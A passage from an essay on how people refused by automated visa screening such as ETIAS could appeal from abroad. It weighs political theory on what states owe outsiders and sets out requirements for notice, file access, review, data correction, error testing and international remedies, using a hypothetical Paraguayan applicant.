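A visa refusal is more like a sanctions listing than like surveillance. Benítez already knows that Spain refused her, and telling her that an appeal had succeeded would reveal no more to a smuggler than the authorisation itself would. The court's neither-confirm-nor-deny reply is therefore a poor model for an ordinary refused traveller. But its practice of letting judges and a cleared advocate read the whole file is a better model than relying on what governments volunteer.

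Neither body would get her to Madrid. If her name really were on the UN list, a successful petition would end the travel ban, but a country could still refuse her under its own law. If an American agency had unlawfully collected her emails and passed information to the State Department, the Data Protection Review Court could order the agency to delete them. But it could not order a consular officer to issue a visa, nor could it tell her that the emails were the reason for the refusal.

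## What an effective appeal from abroad would require

Governments set up the UN Ombudsperson after European judges had begun to annul sanctions, and the Data Protection Review Court because American companies wanted European data. A refused cook in Asunción has no such leverage. The case for giving her an appeal depends on what a state owes to people outside it, and political theorists disagree about that. Some ask whether foreigners should help make the rules on entry. An appeal raises the smaller question of whether a foreigner should get a fair decision under rules that other people made.

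### What theorists think states owe outsiders

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues from a principle that most democrats accept. A person is not independent if others can use force to impose their will on her, even if she has plenty of good options. A democracy may therefore use force only if the people subject to it can take part, as free equals, in deciding how it is used. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should also have a part in deciding how a state controls its border.

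Abizadeh's argument does not commit him to open borders, because citizens and foreigners could agree to let each state set its own entry policy. But no institution exists in which they could reach such an agreement, so he concludes that present border controls lack democratic legitimacy. He thinks foreigners need political standing, so letting them go to court would not be enough.

An email stops Benítez before she reaches the airport, so she never meets a border guard. The theory in Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) still seems to cover her, because it holds that a law coerces people if it authorises officials to use force against them, even if nobody ever does.

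Goodin (2024), another political theorist, starts from the effects of a policy rather than from force. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that it once made sense for neighbours to govern themselves together because their dealings with one another were frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain. People now have such dealings across great distances. He proposes a higher tier of government, with authority only over cross-border matters, in which everyone those matters affect would have a vote.

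Goodin's test gives Benítez a weak claim, since two weeks with a cousin in Madrid is neither a frequent nor a deep connection with Spain. K.A., the Syrian mother whose children live in the Netherlands, has a much stronger one. The principle also gives awkward results in other cases. Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, notes that Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than the number of its students and faculty. If those applicants could vote on admissions, they would probably admit themselves, and the university could hardly go on teaching as it does. Stilz concludes that a group may sometimes decide alone even when the decision matters greatly to outsiders, as long as it respects the limits that justice imposes.

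Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, rejects Abizadeh's premise. He distinguishes coercion from prevention, which rules out one course of action and need not undermine a person's autonomy. He compares a state controlling its border to a homeowner who keeps out an obnoxious neighbour, with police help if necessary, and does not have to give the neighbour a say.

Abizadeh answers that the owner relies on a law of trespass that the neighbour can vote on, whereas a foreigner cannot vote on the law that keeps her out. He also argues that a threat can be coercive even when the person threatened has other options. If Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to a particular Thai restaurant, she coerces him, however many other restaurants he can choose from. This is persuasive about threats of violence, but it does not show that everyone under such a threat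 is entitled to a vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes that a state owes democratic justification only to people who are subject to its force involuntarily and indefinitely, which would exclude a tourist who can holiday elsewhere.

### Voters' control over who comes in

Many democrats hold that citizens must control admission because newcomers change the community that governs itself. Miller argues in *Strangers in Our Midst* that collective self-determination includes deciding who will belong to the future electorate. A government also cannot plan schools, housing or energy use without some idea of how many people will live in the country.

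Abizadeh replies that this argument takes for granted which group is entitled to self-determination. He adds that if a world of many states is valuable because it lets people choose among different ways of life, a state that unilaterally closes its border takes away that choice. Miller can accept that this variety is valuable and still deny that every outsider must be able to choose every way of life.

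But the voters' argument is weaker for short visits than either side's general theory suggests. Benítez will not join the Spanish electorate or need a school place. She would affect Spain's population only if she overstayed, so the argument supports checking whether she is likely to overstay, but not refusing her because of somebody else's record.

Miller (2015) himself starts from the premise, in *Selecting Immigrants*, that all human beings are entitled to equal moral consideration. He accepts that even if an applicant has no right to enter, the state must therefore consider her claim and give her reasonable grounds if it refuses. He compares her to a job applicant, who has no right to the post but is entitled to a fair procedure and, if she is not chosen, to an explanation.

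The grounds must also be relevant. Miller thinks a state that admits John and refuses Jaime owes Jaime a reason for the difference, and that the reason must relate to the state's legitimate purposes. It must be a reason Jaime ought to accept given those purposes, even if he disagrees with it. Miller uses this requirement to rule out selection by race. He is writing about people who want to settle, but the premise also covers people who want to visit.

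A duty to give reasons does not by itself create a duty to provide an appeal. In many countries a rejected job candidate can go to a tribunal only if she suspects something unlawful, such as discrimination, and she cannot ask it to run the competition again. The case for an appeal also depends on the need for someone to check the officer's work. If he refused Benítez because of a stranger's overstay, he has not considered her claim at all, and without a check nobody will discover this.

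### A hearing without a vote

Stilz stresses that a right to plead one's case does not amount to democracy, since a benevolent monarch could let his subjects have advocates and still keep all the power. She wants to keep the idea of democracy precise, but her point also suggests that a state can give outsiders a hearing without sharing power over policy with them. She suggests international courts or oversight bodies where people could contest decisions that affect them without helping to make them. Abizadeh similarly holds that democratic legitimacy concerns how a state makes its laws, not how an official applies them to a particular person.

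A false record, a match with the wrong person, and a careless review can each lead to a refusal, and all three are failures to apply the rules. Voters lose nothing when a reviewer corrects one of them. If the Spanish parliament wants to keep out people who have overstayed, it has no reason to want Benítez refused for another woman's overstay.

Letting a reviewer reassess an applicant's risk takes some control away from voters. If the officer and the reviewer agree that there is a 5 percent chance that Benítez will overstay, and the law does not state how much risk is too much, a reviewer who admits her is setting policy. Legislators can limit this by defining the acceptable risk themselves, or by telling reviewers to intervene only when the officer ignored evidence or had no reasonable basis for the decision.

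An appeal cannot change a lawful rule. If the EU required every visitor to own 5,000 euros, Benítez could prove that officials had counted her savings wrongly and still lose because she had only 3,000. People without a vote also cannot easily protect their right to appeal. In 2013 Britain abolished most appeals against refusals of visas to visit relatives. The applicants could not vote against this, although their relatives in Britain often could. A right in a constitution or the EU Charter is harder to remove, so it is especially valuable to foreigners.

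Some ways to influence a policy fall between a vote and a hearing. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) includes among them a legal duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect people. An immigration ministry could publish the kinds of traits it plans to use in a screening rule and invite comments from anyone, including people abroad. The ministry would still make the final decision, but a group in Asunción could point out that most young women in some districts work in catering.

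### Notice and reasons

Legal scholars have worked out much of what it takes to contest an automated decision, mainly for people inside the deciding country. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examines American agencies that had handed decisions to software. In Colorado, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's welfare benefits system. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that individuals need a right to contest such decisions in addition to general regulation of the technology. They distinguish laws that set out a detailed procedure from those that only state a broad standard.

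Someone abroad needs detailed appeal rules more than a resident does. The GDPR lets people "contest" certain automated decisions and normally gives the authority a month to respond, but it does not set out how the authority must reconsider the decision. A resident of Madrid with a lawyer can go to court to find out what "contest" means, but Benítez needs to know in advance what she may submit, who will read it and whether that person can reverse the refusal.

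An effective appeal first requires notice that software took part in the decision. The ETIAS rules require the public to be given at least 18 items of information about applying, but Karaiskou and Vavoula found that none of them mentions automated decisions or profiling. A general warning would help a little, but most applicants would ignore a standard sentence about "automated means", as they ignore cookie notices. The refusal itself should state whether the software found a record, applied a risk profile or did both, and whether an officer then assessed the case.

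The notice must also give reasons specific to the applicant. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that after a match with a record, officials should name the database and, unless its rules forbid this, the country that entered the data. After a hit on a risk profile, officials should explain in plain language how the profiling works and why it produced this hit, without revealing the exact indicators. They should also set out the facts and law that the officer considered, because describing what a program did does not necessarily provide a legal justification for refusing someone.

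In the first case, an officer might write that Spain had recorded a five-month overstay under the applicant's name in 2027. In the second, he might write that facts she gave about her background matched a pattern associated with overstaying and that he had then considered her job and savings, and explain why these had not satisfied him. An applicant who received the first notice would look for proof of where she was in 2027, while one who received the second would send her employment contract.

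Writing these explanations would take an estimated 31 full-time posts spread over 30 countries, though governments may object that officers have no time for it. Demková (2024), in *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fundamental Rights*, cites a prediction on the ETIAS website that the system will approve about 97 percent of applications automatically. Staff would check the other 3 percent, or 900,000 of 30 million applications a year. If officers refused a third of those and spent ten minutes writing each explanation, they would need 50,000 hours a year. The estimate leaves out the time needed to assess applicants, which the law already requires officers to do.

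### The file and the reviewer

Benítez also needs the file behind the notice, including the record or profile that produced the hit, the officer's notes and the documents he opened. Citron recommended that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Canada, by contrast, deletes Chinook material daily, so nobody can inspect it later.

Authorities will want to withhold some files for security reasons. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that only state security can justify this, for example where a profile concerns terrorism, and that public security more broadly is not enough. They note that the legal basis of ETIAS is mainly the EU's power over borders and visas, so its files are administrative unless there is a specific reason to treat them otherwise. If the authority withholds something, a security-cleared advocate should see it and argue for the applicant,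 who should learn enough of the allegation to answer it.

A reviewer must be able to change the result. The cheapest reviewer is another official in the same ministry, who can correct an obvious mix-up in days but may be reluctant to criticise a colleague. A judge is more independent but usually slower. An internal review with a short deadline, followed by a right to go to court, would serve applicants best, provided the review does not use up the time allowed for going to court.

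Many courts can only annul a refusal and send the case back, which may achieve little, as the Syrian family in *M.N.* found. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar deadlock in *Torubarov* (2019), where Hungarian officials had again refused asylum to a Russian activist after a court overturned their earlier decision and found that he qualified for protection. The Court of Justice held that if the authority disregards a judgment without new facts or law to justify this, the Hungarian judge must replace the refusal with his own decision.

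Limiting when a reviewer can grant an authorisation herself would answer most of the usual objection that judges would end up choosing whom to admit. She could grant it if the refusal rested only on a mistaken record, because the officer would have nothing left to judge. If the error was in the officer's assessment, she would send the case back once, with a deadline, and decide it herself only if the officer ignored her ruling.

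A reviewer who sees the computer's hit first may also trust it too much. Citron proposed training hearing officers to recognise automation bias and requiring them to explain any reliance on a computer's result. A reviewer could also read the applicant's evidence before seeing the hit, which she would still have to consider in the end.

### Corrections that reach other databases

Winning an appeal does not remove every copy of the error. In ETIAS, a country that has evidence of inaccurate data must report it within 14 days, and the unit it contacts must check the data within a month. Karaiskou and Vavoula fear that the Central Unit will forward most correction requests from applicants to national units to save itself work, and recommend guidelines that divide the task clearly.

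Article 19 of the GDPR requires an authority that corrects personal data to notify everyone to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also identify the recipients if the person asks. This duty is a good basis for the fifth requirement, but it does not bind a foreign government that has already acted on the data. In Rahinah Ibrahim's case, one mistaken form had far-reaching consequences.

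A recipient may have its own evidence against the person, so it should have to reconsider its record and tell her the result, rather than delete the record automatically. She should also get a letter confirming that Spain overturned its refusal. Other countries' visa forms often ask whether any state has ever refused the applicant, and a truthful applicant must still answer yes after winning an appeal. The letter would at least let her explain.

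### Testing the rule for errors

No single appeal can show whether a risk profile works, so the sixth requirement is a regular test of how often the profile is wrong and for whom. Testing is difficult because nobody learns what a refused applicant would have done. A government could admit a random sample of the people an immigration rule flagged and count how many overstayed. If 4 out of 100 did, the true rate would probably lie between 1 and 10 percent. Officials would need a larger sample to tell whether these visitors were much riskier than others.

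A government may object to admitting people its own system has flagged. That objection is decisive for a terrorism rule but weak for a rule about overstaying, because officers already clear some flagged visitors and learning whether the rule works is worth a few extra overstays. The visitors whom officers clear also provide some evidence, but they are unrepresentative because the officers chose them.

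The results should cover different groups, and legislators must decide what counts as a fair result. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two cities, and 100 from the first and 20 from the second would overstay. A rule catches 60 percent of those who would overstay from each city, and half of the people it flags in each city would overstay. It still flags 60 of the 900 applicants from the first city who would not overstay, about 7 percent, but only 12 of the 980 from the second, about 1 percent.

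A flag is equally reliable for both cities, yet a harmless person from the first is more than five times as likely to receive one. When people from the two cities overstay at different rates, an imperfect rule cannot be equally reliable for both, catch the same share of overstayers from each and flag the same share of harmless people from each, all at once. A defender of the rule would stress that its flags are equally reliable, and Benítez would stress how many harmless people from her city it burdens. The test cannot settle that dispute, but both sides need its figures to make their case.

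Testing a rule would cost far too much for one appeal but little for each person the rule affects. If a test cost 60,000 euros and the rule flagged 30,000 people a year, that would be two euros for each person flagged that year. Citron similarly noted that expert evidence on software is paid for in one person's hearing but, if it exposes a fault, benefits everyone who later deals with the system.

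### Associations, language, cost and deadlines

Associations should be able to demand such a test and challenge the rule in court. They can collect many refusals, wait for years and continue a case after one applicant has received her visa. Their aims may differ from hers, however. The challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, for example, ended the British streaming tool but reopened no earlier refusals. This is a reason to link associations' claims with those of individual applicants. If a court finds a rule unlawful, the authority should have to write to the people it refused because of that rule and offer them a new decision free of charge.

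Governments also worry that organisations will use the courts to obstruct policies that voters chose. Courts can address much of this concern through ordinary limits, such as requiring an association to have a record of work in the field and dismissing claims that merely express disagreement with the policy.

None of this helps if Benítez cannot use the procedure from Paraguay. She can read a refusal in Spanish but not in Estonian. A lawyer in Madrid may need a formal power of attorney, which she might have to sign before a notary or consul in Asunción while the time limit is running. Applicants should be able to appeal online in the language of their application and name a relative as their representative without formalities. The deadline should run from the day they receive the file. Applicants with a fixed travel date should get a decision before that date if they applied in reasonable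 time.

Even a large number of appeals could cost a government little per application. If it received 30 million applications a year, refused 300,000 and one in ten of those people appealed, it would have 30,000 appeals. At 500 euros each, they would cost 15 million euros, or 50 cents per application, compared with an ETIAS fee of 20 euros. Five hundred euros would pay for a written review, but not a full trial. A written review is probably enough for a short holiday, but a parent who wants to see her children, or a worker who would lose a job, has a stronger claim to an oral hearing by video. Applicants could pay a small fee, refunded if they won, to discourage hopeless appeals.

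### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose ETIAS is running and Benítez applies on 1 March for a trip on 10 April. The software produces two hits. Her name and approximate age match a Spanish record of a woman who overstayed for five months in 2027, and her own details fit a screening rule about young catering workers in Asunción. The Spanish unit refuses her on 5 March. On today's form, the officer could tick "illegal immigration risk" and add a vague sentence doubting that she would go home. Benítez would probably send a letter from her employer, which would not address the mistaken match with the other woman's record.

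With the notice that Karaiskou and Vavoula propose, she would learn of both hits and the dates of the overstay. She would appeal online on 8 March, in Spanish, and name her cousin as her representative. The file would arrive a week later. The passport number in it is not hers, and her payslips show that she was working in Asunción during those five months.

The reviewer rules on 20 March that the record concerns someone else. The refusal also relied on the screening rule, and the file contains no sign that the officer considered Benítez's own circumstances. The reviewer therefore gives the officer five working days to assess her job, savings and return ticket. The officer finds no reason for doubt and issues the authorisation on 26 March.

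The record of the overstay is accurate, so Spain must not delete it. Staff add a note that the two women are different people, mark the March refusal as overturned and notify the other authorities that received it. Benítez gets a letter that she can attach to a future application to Canada.

An association in Madrid collects sixty refusals of women from Asunción and asks for a test of the rule. A year later, the test shows that flagged visitors overstay hardly more often than others, and Frontex withdraws the rule. The Spanish unit then writes to the women it refused because of the rule and offers them a new decision.

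The procedure would have come too late if she had booked a flight for 10 March. If the test had found the rule accurate and a court had found it lawful, she could still have asked an officer to consider her circumstances, but not to ignore her city and job. Only the people who make the rules could have excluded those factors, and she has no vote on the rules.

### Help from outside the deciding state

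Until such a procedure exists, Benítez might ask her own government for help. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963), a consul's functions include arranging representation before local courts and authorities for nationals whose absence prevents them from defending their interests in time. Where Spanish practice and procedure allow, Paraguay's consulate in Madrid could therefore help her find a lawyer or ask the Spanish unit whether it has confused her with someone else. The consulate could do this without accusing Spain of breaking international law.

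Diplomatic protection is a more formal process in which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals as its own claim against the state that caused it. The national must normally have exhausted the remedies available in that state first, unless those remedies offered no reasonable prospect of redress, and their own government may decline to act. The procedure can work in serious cases. In 1998 Guinea sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a businessman who had lived in the Congo for 32 years before it detained and expelled him. The International Court of Justice found in 2010 that the Congo had violated his rights, and in 2012 it awarded 95,000 dollars in compensation.

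A refused tourist usually has no such claim, because international law generally leaves states free to decide which foreigners to admit. Paraguay would have to identify an international obligation that Spain had broken. The treaty against racial discrimination would not cover a rule that flagged Paraguayans as such, because the International Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that the treaty's ban on discrimination by "national origin" does not extend to current nationality. It might cover one aimed at an ethnic group.

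Paraguay could instead raise the refusal figures in talks with the EU. Hundreds of similar refusals would be much better evidence than one, and a government can collect records of them from its citizens. Paraguay might also threaten to restrict European visitors in return, but that would hurt hotels in Asunción before it helped Benítez.

A foreign data protection regulator can help in a more practical way, by forwarding requests. Article 14 of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on personal data, requires each party to help people who live abroad exercise their rights to see and correct their data. People who live in another country that has joined the treaty may send their request through that country's authority. Argentina and Uruguay have joined, so a cook in Buenos Aires could ask the Argentine authority to forward her request to Spain. Benítez could do the same only if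 Paraguay joined. Complaints that involve secret files can also go through a person's own regulator, as Europeans' complaints to the Data Protection Review Court already do.

The Council of Europe's newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only parties that have ratified it. Article 14, on remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, requires governments to document relevant systems and make sure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision. This includes decisions an official made with substantial help from AI, a wider category than the GDPR's solely automated decisions. People must also have an effective way to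 complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights.

These duties resemble the first few requirements for an effective appeal, but they may not apply in Asunción. Article 14 requires a government to provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations do. For European states, the main such obligation is the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people within a state's jurisdiction. *M.N.* places most visa applicants abroad outside that jurisdiction. Governments also need not apply the AI treaty to activities that protect national security, and a hand-written screening rule may not count as AI. A government that ratified the treaty could still give foreign applicants the same information and complaint procedure as its residents, since the treaty sets only a minimum.
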